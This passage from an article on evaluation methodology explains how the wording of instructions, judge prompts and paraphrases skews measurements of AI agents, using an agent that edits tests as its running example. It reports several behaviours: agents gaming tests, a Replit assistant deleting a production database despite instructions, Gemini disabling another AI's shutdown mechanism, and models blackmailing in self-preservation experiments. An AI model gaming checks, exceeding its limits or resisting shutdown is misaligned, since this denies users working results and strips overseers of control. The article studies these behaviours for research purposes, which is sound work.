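| Original instruction, eight wordings | "Make the tests pass." / "Get all the tests to pass." | The rate without a ban, and the wording variance |
| Instruction with a ban, eight wordings | "… Do not edit the tests." / "… Leave the test files as they are." | The rate with a ban |
| Original instruction with a placebo sentence, eight wordings | "… The project is in Python." | The effect of adding any sentence |
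| Several runs of every text | The same text, 12 or 13 times | The repeat-run floor |

The developer should shuffle the runs instead of finishing one batch before starting the next, because the provider's software may change between batches. This perhaps happened when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated an identical condition. Shuffling makes such a change affect every batch about equally.

### How many wordings does the developer need?

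If each condition has m independent wordings, the average wording effect in a condition has a variance of τ²/m. The difference between two conditions then has a variance of 2τ²/m, and its standard deviation is

τ·√(2/m)

With one wording (m = 1), the standard deviation is 1.41τ, as in the developer's original test. With eight wordings and τ = 1, it is 0.5. A drop of one standard deviation then lowers a rate of 40% only to about 29%, so a fall to 14% stands out.

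The table assumes that τ = 1 and that wording effects follow a normal distribution. The last column adds the chance variation from 100 runs per condition, with the runs divided evenly among the wordings.

| Wordings per condition | Standard deviation from wording | 40% after a drop of one standard deviation | Chance that wording alone lowers the log-odds by 1.41 or more | Standard deviation including run-to-run chance |
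|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 14% | 1 in 6 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 20% | 1 in 13 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 25% | 1 in 43 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 29% | 1 in 420 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 32% | 1 in 30,000 | 0.50 |

The developer can gain this precision by spreading the same 100 runs over eight wordings. This lowers the total uncertainty from 1.46 to 0.61, far more than any number of extra runs of a single wording could. Wording and luck together would then produce a drop of at least 1.41 about once in 95 tries.

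All of this assumes that the average ban lowers the rate to 14%. The developer's one ban may have been unusually effective, in which case the average over eight bans will show a smaller drop, or none.

Detecting a small effect takes many more wordings. If the average ban lowers the rate only from 40% to 29%, the developer would need about 31 wordings per condition, even with unlimited runs of each. With fewer, two sets of equivalent wordings would have more than a 1 in 20 chance of producing a gap that large.

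The wordings must also be independent. If all eight bans begin with "Do not edit", they share whatever effect that phrase has, and averaging doesn't remove it. When the wording effects within a condition have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of wordings is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 8 and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of independent paraphrases is about 2.6. A shift of one standard deviation would then lower 40% to about 22% instead of 29%. So it matters that a word-overlap limit applies among the paraphrases as well as between each paraphrase and the original.

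To analyse the runs, the developer can fit a mixed-effects model, which here means the usual logistic regression with one extra term:

log-odds of an edit = a + b·C + u_w

C is 1 if the text contains a ban and 0 if it doesn't, so b is the effect of the ban. The term u_w is the effect of wording w, which the model assumes is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The model estimates τ from the differences between wordings and widens the uncertainty about b accordingly. An ordinary regression without u_w would leave out the uncertainty due to wording.

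In a variant of the design that removes some of the noise, the developer writes eight versions of the task sentence and runs each with and without a ban. The effect of the task sentence is then present on both sides of the comparison and largely cancels. The effect of the ban may differ from one task sentence to the next, so the statistical model needs a second extra term, called a random slope, that lets b vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding a random slope when the condition varies within a prompt, unless the model becomes too complex to fit. The developer should still word the ban differently for each task sentence, because otherwise all eight pairs test the same wording of the ban.

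Eight wordings per condition give only a rough estimate of τ. If the estimate is 1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.6, even with unlimited runs of each wording. The odds of one in 95 are therefore approximate.

### Average, spread or worst case?

The developer wanted to know whether the content of the ban changed the agent's behaviour, and the average over the ensemble is the right figure for that. Each wording's peculiarities are noise for this purpose, and averaging removes most of them.

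Averaging the log-odds across paraphrases gives a different result from averaging the rates. If the log-odds of an edit under a ban average −1.82, the rate under a typical ban is 14%. But with τ = 1 the average rate is about 18%, because the bans that work badly raise it by more than the bans that work well lower it. The average log-odds are better for judging whether the ban had an effect, and the average rate is better for estimating how often users will find their tests edited.

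The spread shows how far a result from one wording applies to others. Suppose again that a typical ban leaves a rate of 14% and that τ = 1. Out of eight bans, the most effective would typically leave about 4%, and the least effective about 40%, which is the rate without any ban. Reporting only the average would be correct, but a reader who wrote their own ban could easily get a very different result. The spread also helps readers interpret earlier tests of the same agent that used one wording per condition.

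If a single failure is serious enough, the worst case matters more than either. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. Knowing that most wordings of the instruction would have worked would be little help to an operator in that position.

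Worst cases are easy to misread because they depend on how many wordings the researchers tried. In the example above, the worst of eight bans would leave a rate of about 40%, and the worst of 32 about 56%. The worst case will look worse for the same agent when a study includes more wordings, so researchers should always report how many they tried.

Luck also inflates the worst case. Suppose all eight bans work equally well, with a true rate of 14%, and the developer runs each 12 times. On average, the worst of the eight will show a rate of about 29%. Before drawing conclusions from the worst wording, the developer should run it again and count only the new runs.

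### Judges and matchers

Wording also affects the tools researchers use to measure behaviour. In many safety tests, a second language model judges whether each reply is harmful, and this judge also works from a written prompt.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected the replies of six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies under 12 prompts. All 12 contained the same definition of harm. They differed in whether the judge assessed each claim in a reply separately or the reply as a whole, and in whether the prompt gave the judge the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

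The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same DeepSeek V3 replies harmful, depending on its prompt. That is a change of 1.36 in log-odds, almost as large as the developer's drop of 1.41. Wording alone accounted for most of this range, since the share varied by up to 20.1 percentage points among three prompts with the same structure and framing. The third wording was the strictest in nearly every comparison. It described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the first described it as a "senior AI safety evaluator".

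The judge's prompt could also change which of two models looked safer. The judge rated more of GLM-5's replies harmful than Claude Sonnet's under one prompt (7.9% vs. 5.8%) and fewer under another (15.0% vs. 16.8%).

The size of the effect differed between models and between categories of request. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, and the rate for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, varied by 5.4. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful, and wording seems to matter most where the judgement is hard. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so the study doesn't show which prompt was the most accurate.

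A researcher who compares two instructions can use the same judge prompt for both, so that a strict judge is strict on both sides, but the wording of that prompt can still affect the measured difference. If a ban makes an agent switch from deleting tests to subtler changes that might or might not count as cheating, a lenient judge would report a large drop in cheating and a strict one a small drop. Researchers can check for this by using several wordings of both the instruction and the judge prompt, and by having people label a sample of the runs.

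The software around an agent can misread a paraphrase too. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, studied agents that carry out the steps of a project as a user asks for them. In two versions of their system, a matcher decided which step each request referred to. The system then told the agent to carry out that step or to decline, for example because it was already done. One of these versions also blocked actions that the project's state didn't allow. The other two versions had no matcher, and the agent saw either only the conversation or the conversation plus an accurate checklist.

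The researchers had another model reword the requests and ran 64 projects in each condition with Qwen3-235B. A project counted as a success only if the agent did every requested step exactly once and did nothing it shouldn't have.

| Version of the system | Success, original requests (%) | Success, reworded requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41 | 50 |
| Checklist | 62 | 61 |
| Matcher, with instructions to the agent | 92 | 58 |
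| Matcher, with instructions and blocked actions | 100 | 78 |

The two versions without a matcher did not change significantly. In the other two, the matcher identified the right step every time with the original requests and about 98% of the time with the reworded ones. Nearly all its errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which replaced "place the main equipment order". The matcher matched it to a different step involving equipment, so the system told the agent that the work was already done or still blocked. The agent followed this message and skipped the step, and one such error is enough to fail a project.

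The agent understood the phrase correctly when the phrase appeared directly in the conversation, so the success rates alone would mislead an observer into concluding that it copes badly with rewording. The matcher was a separate call to the same language model, and it saw only a list of steps and the user's message.

The way a system records an action can also mislead. In the same study, an agent booked work by writing a line with two codes in its reply. When a user mentioned a finished step again, the agent was supposed to confirm that it was done and book nothing. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B still wrote a new booking line in 47% of its replies. In more than half of the cases the researchers examined, it had first stated that the step was already done and would not be booked again. When the agent had to call a tool to book work instead of writing a line, the rate was 2%. Someone counting the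 lines would have concluded that the agent often repeats finished work, but many of those lines came from a habit of ending messages with a booking line.

The developer can avoid most of these problems by comparing the test files before and after each run, which requires neither a judge nor a matcher. Some cheating leaves the test files unchanged, such as writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. To count those cases, the developer needs a person or a judge model to read the code. If a judge model does it, its prompt also needs several wordings.

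## What can a set of paraphrases not fix?

Suppose the developer writes eight wordings of the instruction with a ban on editing the tests and eight without, and the ban lowers the rate of edits under all of them. The quirks of a single sentence can no longer explain the drop. But the result may not hold for wordings unlike those in the set, and the developer still doesn't know why the agent edited the tests.

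### Paraphrases from one writer resemble each other

The developer estimates the wording variance τ from differences within the set, so the estimate is right only if the set resembles a random draw from all the ways people would phrase the instruction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states this assumption formally by treating prompt variants as exchangeable, meaning roughly that no variant is special.

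If one language model writes all eight paraphrases, they are not a random sample of the possible wordings. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) tested whether models would move further from the original when asked for more paraphrases at once, since this should demand more creativity. With two, five or ten paraphrases per request, average similarity to the original stayed between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Asking for more did not move the paraphrases further from the original, though paraphrases that are equally close to it can still differ from one another.

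The resemblance makes the developer overconfident. Suppose τ is 1 across the wordings that users would write, but the effects of paraphrases written by one model have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation within the set will then be only about 0.71, because an effect shared by all eight sentences doesn't create differences between them. The developer would calculate from this that wording adds an uncertainty of 0.35 to the estimated effect of the ban. If the two sets of eight have independent shared effects, the true figure is 1.06. The developer would therefore think a drop of 1.41 was four standard deviations when it was only 1.3.

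Two measurements of the same robot-control system show how much this matters in practice. Li and colleagues had one Claude model write their paraphrases and another check them. On a set of tasks called LIBERO-Goal, these paraphrases lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger relative of OpenVLA, by 10.4 points. A different group's paraphrases lowered it by about 33 points on the same tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to object names, which their own paraphrases always kept and the other group's often replaced.

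The average effect of a set of paraphrases also depends on how many of each kind it contains. On another group of tasks, synonyms lowered OpenVLA's score by 14.8 points, typing errors by 28.8 and restructured sentences by 48.0. Choosing sentences that look as different as possible does not reliably solve this. By Li and colleagues' similarity measure, their more conversational paraphrases were the furthest from the training instructions, but they lowered OpenVLA's score by 10 points less than the main set did.

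Small sets of paraphrases can also understate inconsistency and give imprecise estimates of reliability. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the share of questions that models answered consistently fell with each added paraphrase, up to the fifth. This share cannot rise, because each added wording is another chance to disagree, but a study that stopped at two would have understated the inconsistency. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated 200 studies that each estimated a judge's reliability from three phrasings of its instructions. The middle 90% of the estimates ranged from 0.667 to 0.988, or from a mediocre judge to an almost perfect one.

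Writers with different habits can widen the range of phrasings. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had models rewrite test questions in the styles of invented people. The results varied more than ordinary rephrasings, and some groups of personas lowered performance by up to 35% compared with those rephrasings. But a model still wrote every version, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that phrasings written by people would be a stronger test. The developer could get eight by asking eight colleagues to write one each without seeing the others'.

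### Someone has to decide what counts as the same

Li and colleagues generated about 2,000 candidate paraphrases and filtered them with a similarity score, computed from numerical representations of the sentences, and a Claude model instructed to be a strict judge. The minimum similarity score was 0.55. The filters rejected 118 candidates, 115 because of the judge and only three because of the score. One rejected candidate scored 0.93 for similarity even though it told the robot to drop a bowl onto a plate instead of placing it there.

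The score therefore did almost none of the filtering, and the judge's verdicts are open to dispute, because one of the researchers later thought a third of the tested paraphrases changed the task. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies which of ten tasks the robot should do, OpenVLA dropped 55.8 points on paraphrases that the researcher thought changed the task and 31.8 on the others. So some of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the robot following an instruction whose meaning had changed. Across all the paraphrases OpenVLA received, however, the researcher's verdict did not predict the size of the drop. Leaving out the disputed paraphrases kept every drop within its original margin of error. The researcher's verdicts came from one person who knew the hypotheses, so they can't settle which paraphrases kept the original task.

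The household benchmark of Kim and colleagues includes a harder case. It counts "is the book in the sidetable yet?" as a paraphrase of "put a book in sidetable". Taken literally, the paraphrase is a question, and someone who looks at the table and says "no" has answered it properly. Between two people who had already agreed that the book should go there, it would be a reminder to put it there. The benchmark's agents receive the sentence as their goal and can only act, not reply, so reading it as a request is reasonable. The annotators accepted nearly all the paraphrases they saw, but they had to decide whether each sentence instructed the same task as the original, which assumes that the sentence is an instruction.

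Whether two sentences are equivalent depends on the situation as well as the words. A coding agent can usually reply, so if the developer writes "Are the tests passing yet?", an agent that runs the tests, reports three failures and changes nothing has behaved well. Including this question as one of the eight wordings would add an edit rate near zero and inflate the estimate of τ.

Some researchers avoid the problem by allowing very little variation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) permits only typing errors, line breaks, and synonyms for verbs and adjectives, and treats a fully reworded sentence as a new measuring instrument. This is consistent, but the resulting paraphrases are too alike and represent few of the ways users write. A looser filter lets in paraphrases that clarify the original. The developer can publish the paraphrases and report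 the result twice, once for the whole set and once for the wordings that no reader disputed.

### What every wording of a ban has in common

Li and colleagues mainly asked whether a robot could overcome the effects of wording by consulting several paraphrases at once. At every step, their method, called paraphrase consensus, gave the system the same camera image with several paraphrases of the instruction, compared the resulting actions, and carried out the one closest to all the others. The table shows the results for OpenVLA on 250 attempts per method.

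| How the system chose its action | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Training instruction only | 85.6 |
| One paraphrase, kept for the whole attempt | 47.6 |
| Consensus of three paraphrases | 53.2 |
| The paraphrase that gave the most confident action | 57.6 |
| Consensus of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8 |
| Consensus of four random samples from the training instruction | 86.4 |

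Three paraphrases together did little better than one, and the difference could be chance. Adding the training instruction to the group helped, but the system still did much worse than with that instruction alone. Li and colleagues explain this with a standard decomposition of error. If each of K instructions leads to the correct action a* plus a systematic error b_k and a random error ε_k, the expected squared error of the average action Ā is

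E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

The last term comes from random errors and shrinks as K grows. The systematic-error term shrinks only if those errors cancel one another. OpenVLA was trained on one fixed sentence per task, so every paraphrase was unfamiliar, and the errors this caused mostly did not cancel.

Averaging over paraphrases has the same limit in a prohibition test, even though the developer isn't trying to find the best action. Whether the agent reads "Do not edit the tests" or "Leave the test files as they are", it learns that it is able to change the tests and that somebody expected it might. This introduces the idea to an agent that had not considered it. Every paraphrase of the ban would do the same, so averaging over a hundred of them would not remove any of the effect.

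Some evidence suggests that naming a forbidden thing can backfire, at least for words. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models "do not mention X" and found that X became more accessible immediately afterwards. The effect grew when a longer distracting text followed, whereas repetition helped the models suppress the word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studied the same kind of ban, naming the forbidden word raised its probability in just over a quarter of the cases where models broke the ban. Avoiding a word differs from leaving a file alone, and most bans on cheating do reduce it. Even then, naming the cheating may partly offset the ban's effect, so that the developer sees only the net reduction.

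Two controls can help separate these effects. One mentions the possibility without forbidding it ("The test files are in a folder you can write to."), and the other sets the limit without naming the act ("Change only the program."). If mentioning the folder raises the rate of edits, the ban also suggests the act it forbids, which offsets some of its effect. Some content common to all the paraphrases can't be removed, since any rule implies that someone cares whether the agent follows it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* makes the general point that averaging within a design reduces the variation between randomly chosen prompts, but only averaging over different designs reduces the effect of a fixed choice. In the developer's case, a different design might put the rule in the project's documentation instead of the request.

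### Averages that hide a combination

Suppose the developer tests two wordings of a ban in two projects, and without a ban the agent edits the tests in 40% of runs in each project. In the first project, the tests sit at the bottom of the program file. "Do not edit the tests" lowers the rate to 10%, but "Leave the test files as they are" has no effect because there are no separate test files. In the second project, the tests read their expected answers from a data file in the test folder. "Leave the test files as they are" lowers the rate to 10%, but "Do not edit the tests" has no effect because the agent changes the data file. The rate averages 25% for each wording and for each project. From these averages, the developer would conclude that the ban helps moderately and that its wording doesn't matter, although each wording works well in one project and not at all in the other.

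The effect of wording also differs between models in measurements of their internal states. A probe can look for a direction in a model's internal state that separates prompts announcing an evaluation from prompts announcing real use. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested several versions of each announcement, wrapped around identical task text. A large part of the variation came from the interaction between model and prompt, so the ranking of the models changed with the prompt. Averaging over prompts can fix such a comparison, but adding more tasks can't.

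Averaging over paraphrases helps, but it also hides differences between types of paraphrase, as Chataigner and colleagues found when they sorted paraphrases by type. The robot results are also uneven across tasks. When Li and colleagues accounted for how the results might have differed with other tasks, the error range around OpenVLA's 38-point loss widened from 31–45 points to 22–53.

To find such effects, the developer has to run every wording in every project and look at the individual cells. The regression then needs two further terms:

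log-odds of an edit = a + b·C + u_w + v_s + z_ws

Here v_s is the effect of project s, and z_ws is the effect peculiar to wording w in project s. The number of runs needed grows quickly. Testing eight wordings with and without a ban in six projects, with 12 runs per cell, takes 1,152 runs, and 12 runs per cell are enough to detect only large values of z_ws.

### Steady behaviour from an agent that ignores the instruction

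An agent that behaves the same under every paraphrase may have understood them all, or it may not depend on the instruction at all. Li and colleagues separated these cases by giving the robot the instruction for a different task in the same set. The scene and the definition of success stayed the same, so a robot that still succeeded had not needed the instruction. They used a fluent instruction for a real task because a blank one might simply confuse the system. From the two success rates they computed

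share = (correct − wrong) / correct

which is the fraction of the success that depends on reading the right instruction. It is an upper limit, since a wrong instruction can also actively mislead.

| System and tasks | Success, right instruction (%) | Success, wrong instruction (%) | Share that needs the instruction (%) | Change under a paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 85.6 | 2.4 | 97 | −38.0 |
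| OpenVLA, Object | 87.6 | 1.2 | 99 | −15.6 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 76.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23 | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2 | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −10.4 |

On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the right object 96% of the time even when the instruction named another, because it could infer the task from the scene. Paraphrases could hardly hurt a system that barely used the instruction, so the last column alone makes OpenVLA-OFT look robust to rewording on these tasks. Paraphrases did lower its performance on the Goal tasks, where it needed the instruction.

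A system can depend on the instruction and still be robust to paraphrase. A third system, π0.5, depended on the instruction for 67% of its success on the Object tasks, but paraphrases changed its success there by only one point.

Li and colleagues also used the probe to check a remedy, which was to train OpenVLA further on paraphrased instructions. After this training, paraphrases no longer lowered its success. The training could have taught the system to ignore language, but it still failed almost every time when given a wrong instruction. The probe can miss subtler failures, though. On the Spatial tasks, the retrained system lost only 1.9 points on paraphrases that the researcher thought had changed the task, so it may have learned to treat some different requests as the same. Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their labels whether it did.

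The developer can run the equivalent check with an instruction that should reverse the behaviour, such as "The program is correct. Update the tests to match it." If edits rise to nearly 100% under this instruction and fall under every ban, the agent is responding to what the developer writes about tests. If the rate stays near 40% under every instruction, a steady rate across paraphrases does not show that the agent understood them. A rate near zero under every ban is also uninformative if the agent would not have edited that project's tests anyway.

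### A result that holds in every wording still fits several goals

Even if the developer solves all these problems, the drop from 40 edits to 14 has several possible explanations. The agent may aim to pass the tests but obey explicit rules, it may have misread the request, or it may edit less when it thinks someone is watching. All three predict a drop under every wording of the ban, so telling them apart takes a different kind of evidence. Such disagreements can last a long time even when both sides accept the data, as in the discussion under Google DeepMind's shutdown study.

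If an agent misbehaves only because two of its instructions conflict, the misbehaviour should stop when the conflict is removed, as Gemini's resistance did when the shutdown came after the task. The developer could drop "Make the tests pass" and ask only for the bug to be fixed. An agent that edited tests only because it was following the wording of the request should then stop, while one that learned in training to aim for passing tests should keep editing them.

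Results from different set-ups can be hard to reconcile. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The team noted that companies almost never use such language in their actual prompts. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left it out, but in their experiments Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI system, with which it had a good working history, in 99.7% of trials. Emphasising the goal therefore can't be the only cause of such behaviour. However, the two groups studied different acts in different scenarios, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the emphasis.

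Removing a conflict can also take away a model's reason to act on an aim without removing the aim. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment in which giving ten models an externally governed channel for escalating a problem cut their rate of blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21%. That is a fall of 3.9 in log-odds, almost as large as the effect of the shutdown warning. Both a model that was worried about the company and one that wanted to survive and saw a safer way to argue its case would use the channel.

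A developer can also test an agent's goal by changing whether the act would work. If a separate, untouched copy of the tests decides the outcome, an agent that edits tests to get its work accepted should stop, but an agent that edits them because it thinks they are out of date has no reason to. This comparison can separate two goals that a ban on editing tests cannot, however it is worded. But an agent that wants to see "all tests passed" on its own screen would also carry on, and the developer could mistake it for the one that thinks the tests are out of date.

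The agent must also notice the new fact and believe it. A sentence about a separate copy of the tests suggests that the developer expects tampering, which is the same kind of problem that a ban raises. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this kind of change had less predictable effects than goal conflicts did, so an agent's failure to respond is weak evidence about its aims.

An agent's written reasoning can suggest why it acted. An agent that writes "this test contradicts the specification" seems to have a different motive from one that writes "deleting the test is quickest". The reasoning can also show whether the model took the scenario seriously. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that in Anthropic's blackmail experiments, models blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real.

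What a model writes may still have little influence on what it does. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by removing sentences from models' reasoning in a blackmail scenario and letting the models continue from that point many times. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stopped reappearing after one to four removals, sooner than any other kind of sentence, and had almost no effect on the final decision. The models committed to blackmail in sentences that worked out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair. The researchers concluded that the talk of survival was more a rationalisation than a cause.

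This makes it risky to infer a goal from a model's explanation, but it does not show that the model had no such goal, since an aim could shape the plan without being written down. Examining internal states instead of written reasoning has the same problem with wording, because the result depends on the prompts researchers used to build the probe. The other kinds of evidence also depend on wording. Telling an agent about a separate copy of the tests, or dropping a request, changes the text it reads, so the developer needs several wordings of those changes as well.
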